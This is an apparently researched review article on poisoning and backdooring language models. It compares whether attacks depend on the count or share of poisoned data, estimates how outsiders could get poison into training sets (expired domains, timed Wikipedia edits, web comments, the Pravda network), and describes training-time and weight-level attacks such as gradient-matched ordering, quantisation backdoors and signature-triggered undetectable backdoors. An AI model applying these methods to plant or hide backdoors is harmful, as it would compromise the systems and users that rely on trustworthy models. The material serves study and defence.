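| Hostile answers about Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
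| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.06 more on the code backdoor. The code backdoor is the closest of the three to what Souly and colleagues planted, and its trend could easily be chance.

Google's Gemma 2 was the one family whose larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the opposite trend among the remaining families became significant for all three datasets, but having different results is a poor reason to exclude a family. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

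This is fair evidence that larger models learn some kinds of poison faster during fine-tuning. If the same holds in pretraining, Souly and colleagues may have found a constant count because larger models' faster learning offset a slight dilution of the poison by clean data. Bowen and colleagues' results can't settle whether the number or the rate of poisoned examples matters, because all their datasets were the same size and 1% always meant 50 examples.

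### An attack that follows the percentage

At least one attack, described in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), does depend on the poison rate. *Phantom Transfer* adapted subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. A teacher model with a hidden instruction to feel warmly about a particular person, country or religion gave brief answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed answers that referred to the target or showed detectable warmth towards it. Student models trained on the rest still came to favour the target, even when the student and teacher belonged to different model families.

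To find out how much poison this took, they trained a Gemma 3 model on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 answers, with Catholicism as the target, and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, because the poisoned share was 40% in both.

The attack's success also depended on the kind of request. When all 5,000 answers were poisoned, the student named Catholicism more than half the time if the requests were open-ended, such as a request for a story, but less than 20% of the time if they were more constrained. Open-ended requests presumably give the teacher more room to express the hidden preference, so the number of poisoned examples alone can be misleading even within one attack.

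The effect also grew with model size. Draganov and colleagues repeated the attack with 30 public figures as targets and three sizes of Gemma 3. A larger proportion of the targets gained favour with the largest model than with the two smaller ones, which agrees with the trend Bowen and colleagues found.

The evidence for the percentage rule is weaker than the evidence for a constant count. The larger dataset was only twice the size of the smaller one, and the comparison used one target and one student model. An outsider also couldn't come close to poisoning 40% of a pretraining dataset. Still, if the count alone had decided the outcome, doubling the count should have made a visible difference.

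### A spam filter with ten times the mail

The toy spam filter suggests why the two attacks might follow different rules. Give it ten times as much clean mail: 10,000 spam mails, 2,000 of them containing "invoice", and 10,000 legitimate mails, 200 of them containing it. To bring the odds for "invoice" down to even, the attacker now needs 1,800 poisoned mails, ten times as many as before:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{11{,}800}\times\frac{2000/10{,}000}{2000/11{,}800}=1$$

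The poison rate is 8.3% in both the small filter and the large one. For the token that no clean mail contains, ten poisoned mails are still enough:

$$\frac{1/10{,}002}{11/10{,}012}\approx\frac{1}{11}$$

Here the poisoning rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the effect is the same because the 18,000 extra emails contain no evidence about the token.

Some triggers would fall in between. Suppose the attacker picks a token that occurs in 0.5% of the clean mail, equally often in spam and legitimate mail. Ten poisoned mails containing it cut the odds of spam by a factor of 2.6 in the small filter, but only 1.2 in the large one. The number of poisoned mails the attacker needs in the filter therefore grows with the amount of clean data on that particular association, not with the size of the whole corpus, as in the earlier brand comparisons.

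This fits both experiments. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never appear in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text didn't compete with them. Phantom Transfer's percentage test had no trigger, so every clean answer showed the student how to answer without the hidden preference, and adding more of them moved it back towards neutral.

The Llama result may depend on which kind of clean data was added. The training sets included harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. These were the clean examples most similar to the poison, and Souly and colleagues always used as many of them as poisoned examples. Most of the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which have little bearing on what to do with a harmful request, so the experiment leaves open what adding thousands of refusals would do. They might dilute the backdoor, or they might sharpen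 it, as similar clean examples did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with number lists.

Unlike the spam filter in the illustration, backdoors in language models seem to need a minimum amount of poison before they work at all. In the filter, the first poisoned mail already halves the odds and each further one adds a little. *SilentCall* (2026), which fine-tuned agents to make hidden tool calls, looked for the minimum by varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and near the minimum it depended on the random seed.

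The clean data in *SilentCall* did not protect against the backdoor, but it helped keep the backdoor hidden. In runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models made the hidden call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

### A theory written in terms of the rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer an exact mathematical treatment, but of a different quantity. They ask how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its training data is corrupted. Their measure of the damage compares perplexity on clean text for a poisoned model and a matching clean one:

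$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1$$

In the language models they trained, $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law $C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ wasn't a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length.

A fractional exponent needs explaining, because in a smooth problem the exponent should be 2. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that minimise the clean loss, $H$ the curvature of the loss there, and $g$ the difference between the slope of the poison's loss and that of the clean loss. Poison moves the minimum by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it raises the clean loss in proportion to the square of the distance, and doubling the poison would quadruple the damage.

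To get other exponents, Halder and colleagues built a linear model with $P$ weights and $D$ training examples, each of which carries information about only one weight. The size $U$ of a clean example has a heavy tail, with $\Pr(U>u)=u^{-q}$, so rare large examples carry much of the signal. The learner caps each example's influence at $\tau$. A higher cap preserves more of the clean signal but also gives the poison more influence, and the best cap depends on $\varepsilon$.

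The result then depends on how many examples there are per weight. If there are only a few, most weights receive no poison. A weight that does receive some has too little clean data to outweigh it, and ends up with a squared error of order $\tau^2$. With positive constants $K$ and $C'$, the damage is

$$\Delta\approx K\tau^{-q}+C'\varepsilon\tau^2,\qquad\text{and at the best cap}\qquad \Delta\propto\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$$

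The first term is the clean signal lost to the cap. If examples are plentiful, every weight receives both clean data and poison, and the clean data dilutes the poison's influence on each to about $\varepsilon\tau$. With constants $A$ and $B$,

$$\Delta\propto\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2,\qquad\text{and at the best cap}\qquad \Delta\propto\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$$

For $q=2$ the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful. Simulations of the linear model matched both exponents. The extension to language models rests on hypotheses about training that Halder and colleagues haven't proved, and they used higher poison rates than most work on attacks.

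The poisoning rate is $\varepsilon=m/D$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples. If $q=2$ and the model grows in proportion to the data, so that the number of examples per weight stays fixed, the damage is proportional to $\sqrt{m/D}$. With a hundred times as much data and the same $m$, the damage falls to a tenth, and the attacker can keep it constant only by adding poisoned examples in proportion to the data. The theory therefore predicts that overall quality on clean text depends on the rate of poisoning rather than the number of poisoned examples. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results, because a backdoor leaves performance on clean text almost unchanged and so would have little effect on $\Delta$.

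### Does the theory support the spam-filter example?

It does so only by analogy. The scarce-data case shares the idea that poison dominates where little clean data counteracts it. But the linear model has no trigger. The poison affects weights at random and $\Delta$ averages over all of them, while a backdoor's success rate depends only on inputs that contain the trigger.

We can get closer to a backdoor by asking what the model does with a weight that no clean example touches, a case Halder and colleagues don't single out. Suppose $m$ poisoned examples all push this weight towards a value $v$. Up to a scaling factor, their formula for the learned weight reduces to

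$$v\,\frac{m}{m+\varrho D/P}$$

where $\varrho$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. They derive their exponents with no penalty. In that case a single poisoned example moves the weight all the way to $v$, however much clean data there is, which is the spam-filter result in an extreme form.

With a penalty, the attacker instead needs $m=\varrho D/P$ poisoned examples to move the weight halfway. If the data grow tenfold and the model stays the same size, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples, even though none of the new data concerns the trigger. If the model grows in proportion to the data, as it does under the Chinchilla rule, the number stays the same. The filter's add-one smoothing behaves differently because it adds two imaginary mails to each pile however much data there is.

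Even when the clean data contains no evidence about a trigger, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not stay constant as the training set grows, because it also depends on how the training procedure restrains the weights. In extra runs, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text fourfold for models of the same size, and the backdoor took hold equally well. This suggests that any such effect was small in their training set-up.

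### The popular version of the result

People who cite the 250-document result often leave out its conditions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a general rule that the number of poisoned samples matters and their share of the training data doesn't. Draganov and colleagues, whose own attack doesn't follow that rule, say the earlier work showed that a small number of samples compromises frontier models, but the largest model Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion weights. The loosest version of the claim is that 250 documents can corrupt any model in any way.

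*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible. But it points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result doesn't show that 250 documents would install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

Gibberish is an easy payload because the model doesn't have to get anything right. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples, and later work suggests that it can. *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples even in fine-tuning, where fewer than 100 had taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 poisoned documents in pretraining and got an agent to run a malicious command on only 1.4%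 of triggered prompts. Its stronger results required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus. These studies used different models, triggers and training methods, so their numbers can't be used to rank behaviours by difficulty, but they do show that 250 poisoned documents aren't enough for every attack.

For default shifts, it may still be right to measure the poison needed as a percentage of the training data, as older work did. Alber and colleagues' estimate for false medical articles assumed a fixed share. Reliable medical text tends to grow with the corpus and competes directly with the false articles, so there is little reason to expect 250 false articles to be enough.

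To install even a gibberish backdoor, an attacker needs the model to train on 250 poisoned documents. Developers filter and deduplicate what they collect from the web, so the attacker might have to publish many more pages for 250 to get through.

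## Can an outsider get poisoned text into training data?

Anyone can publish text on the web, but a page has to pass through several steps before a model trains on it. First, the page has to be collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers rely on the free archive of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that the Mozilla Foundation describes as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Each monthly release covers about two billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

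An extraction tool then reduces each page's code to plain text, and it may remove the poisoned text along with the menus. Filters reject pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. Deduplication removes copies, which hinders an attacker who publishes the same page many times. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the remaining text. An outsider controls none of these steps and usually can't see the result.

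### Lapsed domains

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive or legally risky. Anyone who wants the dataset must download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the websites have closed and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys one of these names decides which images later users download from that domain.

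Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of this attack for ten datasets. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Older lists contain more expired domains, but new lists contain some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

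To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, logged the requests, and answered every request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions, which are stored in the dataset's list. To work around this, Carlini and colleagues picked images whose captions already contained the word they wanted. They replaced 1,000 such images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture for 60% of the targets. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as sexually explicit, and succeeded for 90% of the targets.

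They also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset they found only one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M either.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and an edit that is live when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Articles are copied in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour.

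A malicious edit fails if it comes after the snapshot, or if someone reverts it beforehand. For $N$ articles, the share of edits that would get in is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(1-r_i)$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before its snapshot and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the probability that someone reverts it in time. Using 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues put this at 6.5% for English Wikipedia with the best timing. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure 25.3%.

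The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into a snapshot than as the share of the site an attacker could poison. Nobody could poison that share in practice, since it would mean editing every article in a day without the site blocking the accounts. But an attacker who cares about one article can try again at the next snapshot. The researchers made no edits themselves.

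### What the maintainers did

A dataset's maintainer can stop the domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The downloading program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. But this check also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

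Six of the ten datasets had added hashes by the time the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users would rather have the extra data. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's snapshots take articles in random order, or that each snapshot be held for a day and then updated with any corrections from trusted editors. They estimated that a day's delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

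The conference's reviewers objected that these attacks work only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl as a whole, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who checks it.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in such a corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

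$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page takes comments})\times P(\text{comment survives extraction})\times P(\text{page survives filtering})$$

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools that produced the Dolma 3 training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three percentages suggests that a poisoned comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

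At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that planted Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, would take about 190,000 attempts.

| Step | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,300 |
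| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of those 190,000 attempts are on pages without a comment section, which an attacker can skip. That leaves about 6,500 comments to post, or about 2,600 if the attacker posts only on English pages and the other rates stay the same.

However, the estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a comment section. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429, or 23%, had forms that accepted posts without an account. Graf and colleagues never posted on live websites, for good ethical reasons, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and a crawler might not return before somebody deletes the comment. If nine in ten comments were lost for such reasons, the attacker would need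 to post 65,000 comments, which is still feasible with automated posting.

A more serious problem is that a comment contains much less poisoned text than the documents in the backdoor experiment. Those documents averaged roughly 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments may not be as effective as 250 documents. The type of payload also matters. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned pages, 65.3% of planted brand claims survived but only 1.2% of gibberish payloads did.

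A 0.13% share of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments, which is nearly 70 million pages in a single release.

What the comments said had little effect on whether they passed the filters. In one trial, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every stage. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival didn't improve significantly. Both results would make sense if the filters score each page as a whole, because a short comment would barely change the score. Deduplication removed nothing, presumably because the same comment on two different articles doesn't make the articles duplicates. All of these figures come from one open pipeline, so other developers'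 filters could give quite different results.

Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements, another possible way to put text on many websites at once, did not get advertisers' text into Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, so it captures only the empty slots that advertisements would later fill. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. The little text outside those frames came from Google or stray code, not from advertisers.

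### Did chatbots learn from the Pravda network?

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone seems to read them. One site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

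The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the real audience was probably AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A chatbot can repeat a false article because it trained on the article, in which case the claim is in its weights, or because it searched the web while answering and put the article into its prompt. The second process, called retrieval, doesn't change the weights, and the company can stop it by blocking the website.

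In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this result as being about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about the chatbots' "retrieved data". Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, has since described grooming as an effort to shape what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

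A later audit found much lower rates. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, giving each prompt eight times to each chatbot (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers in which the chatbot had called the claim disinformation.

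Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage "data voids" and argue that the gaps explain the links better than grooming does. The researchers would have expected successful grooming to produce links across all kinds of questions.

Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations. Poison works best where clean text is scarce, so a successful poisoning campaign would also show up mainly on obscure questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as the target of grooming. The audit is convincing evidence that the problem was small in April 2025, but it can't show whether the false answers it found came from training or retrieval. Gemini gave about two-thirds of those answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came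 from Copilot.

DFRLab looked at sources of training data and found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether a model had memorised propaganda, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

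But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether any model had learned from the network. The model also failed to produce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Being archived therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the text. A model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence also won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about them.

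DFRLab nevertheless concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. That conclusion holds for the RT article if "compromised" just means that the model trained on it. For Pravda, the evidence so far shows only that the text has reached an archive developers draw from, and that some chatbots have found and cited it through search.

The network can also reach models indirectly. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* counted more than 1,900 links to it across 44 language versions of Wikipedia, which could lead both crawlers and chatbots to the sites. At least one developer has responded by removing the network from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). Blocking known domains is easy, but it misses the same articles on sites that nobody has listed yet.

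### Poisoning as protest

In 2026 some opponents of AI began to poison data openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January, asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the project's website describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity that the project wants to damage. A source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

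*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,000 of the project's documents and generated candidate search strings from them to try to trace the poison across the web, but every error confirmed by hand occurred only once. The system creates a new document for each request, and the parts that do recur are harmless material from its sources, so searching for a known error can't reveal where the poison has spread.

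The same variety probably makes the poison weaker. Large models tolerate a lot of random error, and thousands of unrelated bugs don't teach one consistent wrong rule the way a repeated trigger and payload do. The bugs can still lower a model's general quality, but on Halder and colleagues' theory that damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a volunteer project would have to fill a noticeable part of the web's code to hurt a large developer. Smaller developers are more exposed because, as DFRLab notes, they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it carefully. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage.

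A Reddit group devoted to poisoning has gathered 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary again relied on retrieval, drawing on current search results, so it is not evidence that a model had learned the claim.

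### Is the attacker's access realistic?

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a production language model acquired a backdoor from web data, so the case for worrying about this route is based on experiments and estimates. Such a backdoor could still exist undetected, because one with a rare trigger gives no sign of its presence in ordinary use.

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most poisoning experiments assume the attacker has too much access. Their survey covers every stage from pretraining to deployment, and nearly all the attacks in it require an attacker who can already insert or change data. In practice, developers often keep their datasets secret, clean web text thoroughly, and supervise the writing and checking of post-training data.

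For pretraining, Carlini et al. and Graf et al. have largely answered the objection, because they measured attackers' access to training data instead of assuming it. Keeping the data secret helps a developer only a little, since everyone knows it comes mainly from the public web. Cleaning the data helps more, but in Graf et al.'s test it removed pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. He et al. themselves cite the web-crawling work as the kind of realistic study they want to see.

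The objection is stronger for post-training data, which an outsider can't reach by publishing a web page. But a contractor who writes or rates examples can reach it, as can a company that sells finished datasets. Supervision doesn't remove this risk, because somebody still has to write the answers, and fewer than 100 poisoned answers can be enough. There seems to be no counterpart to HALFLIFE that estimates how many bad examples from a contractor would get past a developer's checks.

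## What can an attacker do who controls the training process or the weights?

Someone who runs the training, or who wrote the software for it, can leave the dataset clean and change how the training uses it, so inspecting the data won't reveal the attack. A company that trains models for customers has this control, and so does a programmer who contributes to a popular training library. Anyone can download an open model, change its weights and publish the result.

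### Clean data, tampered training

Training normally takes examples in random order, one batch at a time. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker who controls only the order can still plant a backdoor. The attacker works out the update that a poisoned batch would cause, then searches the clean data for a batch that causes nearly the same one:

$$\min_{B\subset D_{\text{clean}}}\ \big\|\nabla_\theta L(B)-\nabla_\theta L(B_{\text{poison}})\big\|$$

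No training example contains the trigger, but the weights change roughly as if some did. *Winter Soldier* also relied on matching gradients, but the dataset's owner had to write new text to do so. An attacker who only wants to damage the model has an easier job. In the data-ordering experiments, a single pass through the data in a hostile order could slow learning or undo earlier progress.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, also in 2021, attacked the code that computes the loss. Their altered code makes poisoned copies of each batch in memory and adds the loss on those copies to the ordinary loss, so the model learns both the main task and the backdoor, as it would from poisoned data. The copies are discarded after each step and never enter the stored dataset. The attacker doesn't need to see the data or the model beforehand. In one test, a sentiment classifier learned to rate reviews as positive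 whenever they named a particular film director.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own private data and send only their changes to a server, which averages them. Let $G$ be the shared model and $L_i$ the version that participant $i$ returns. With $n$ participants, the new shared model is

$$G'=G+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G)$$

In federated learning, a server averages the models returned by $n$ participants, who all start from the shared model $G$. An attacker can replace the shared model with a backdoored model $X$ by returning $G+n(X-G)$. If the other participants' changes are small, as they are late in training, the average is close to $X$. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed in 2018 that one participant could use this method to give a backdoor a 100% success rate in one round. A server could reject a change this large, but some systems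 encrypt individual contributions for privacy and reveal only their sum.

### More control at the same poison rate

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much an attacker gains by controlling the training process as well as the data. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in a row of blank "mask" tokens over many steps. In training, the software masks random tokens in a text and the model learns to restore them.

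The data-only attack put a trigger word in the first half of a text and the attacker's target at the start of the second half. ShadowMask made the same edits and also changed the masking. In poisoned examples, it replaced tokens with the trigger word instead of the mask, which trained the model to turn trigger words directly into the target.

The experiments used models with 139 million weights, two text collections and two trigger-target pairs. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates across the four combinations. The fine-tuning runs started from a clean model and updated about 45% of its weights.

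| Poison rate | From scratch, ShadowMask | From scratch, data only | Fine-tuned, ShadowMask | Fine-tuned, data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79–100% | 0–9% | 34–90% | 0–1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 63–93% | 88–98% | 0–37% |
| 1% | 93–100% | 72–93% | 90–100% | 2–84% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 86–98% | 91–98% | 41–91% |

Controlling the training process helps an attacker most when little of the data is poisoned. In models trained from scratch, the data-only attack worked nearly as well as ShadowMask once the poison rate reached 2.5%. At a 1% rate, it had trouble with some target lengths. It almost never produced a one-token target, and it produced a 36-token target only 24% to 53% of the time, while ShadowMask succeeded more than 87% of the time at every length.

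The comparison is a little unfair to data poisoning because the poison rate counts examples, not how often the trigger appears in them. A poisoned example in the data-only attack contains the trigger once, but ShadowMask can put the trigger at every position it covers, so some of ShadowMask's advantage may come from repetition. Cao and colleagues also designed the data-only attack themselves because they knew of no earlier attack on these models, and a better data-only attack might narrow the gap.

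### Changing a finished model

An attacker with the weights can skip training altogether. Much of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying an internal vector $k$ by a matrix $W$. If $k$ represents some name or trigger, and the attacker wants the layer to output $v$ for it, they can replace $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Now $W'k=v$, while any vector at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before. Practical editing methods refine this formula to disturb other inputs less. In 2023 a French company, Mithril Security, edited an open model in this way so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. For this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, the company put the model on a public hub, where it looked just like the real one, according to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*.

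Editing a model's weights directly may be becoming less useful to attackers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. But an attacker who can edit the weights can also fine-tune them.

Another attack exploits quantisation, which shrinks a model by rounding its weights to a coarser scale. If the scale has only whole numbers, weights of 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then train within those limits until the full-precision model behaves well. Because the rounded weights are still those of the malicious model, quantisation brings the malicious behaviour back. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on language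 models that seemed harmless at full precision but, once quantised, wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker or refused ordinary requests. A user who tests only the full-precision download can therefore miss malicious behaviour in the quantised copy they run.

### A digital signature as the trigger

A thorough enough tester might still find any of these backdoors by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to construct one that testing cannot find. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

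The construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The company treats each application as a message $m$ followed by some unimportant digits $z$. If $h$ is the honest classifier, the bank receives

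$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases}\text{the company's chosen answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the company replaces $z$ with a signature of $m$. However many applications the bank tests, it will almost certainly never hit a valid signature by chance. If each message had one valid signature among $2^{256}$ strings, a billion random guesses would find it with probability about $10^{-68}$.

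"Undetectable" here means that a tester who can submit inputs and see outputs, with any realistic amount of computing power, cannot tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. This property is called black-box undetectability. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most cryptographers believe. Collecting examples of the backdoor at work doesn't help either, because a signature for one application is useless for another.

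The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who reads the model's code or weights. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check, so such a tester might find it and know that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

They also proved that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that gradient descent does not change its weights. This would protect the backdoor from further training, but a bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

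### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their other main result covers white-box testers, who have the full weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The training procedure draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer follows this procedure faithfully, on the customer's own data, but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. The rigging guarantees a secret vector $k$ for which every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input moves each cosine half a turn:

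$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the classification flips.

A tester could detect the backdoor only by distinguishing the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers think even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. A similar backdoor for a more common type of one-hidden-layer network relies instead on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

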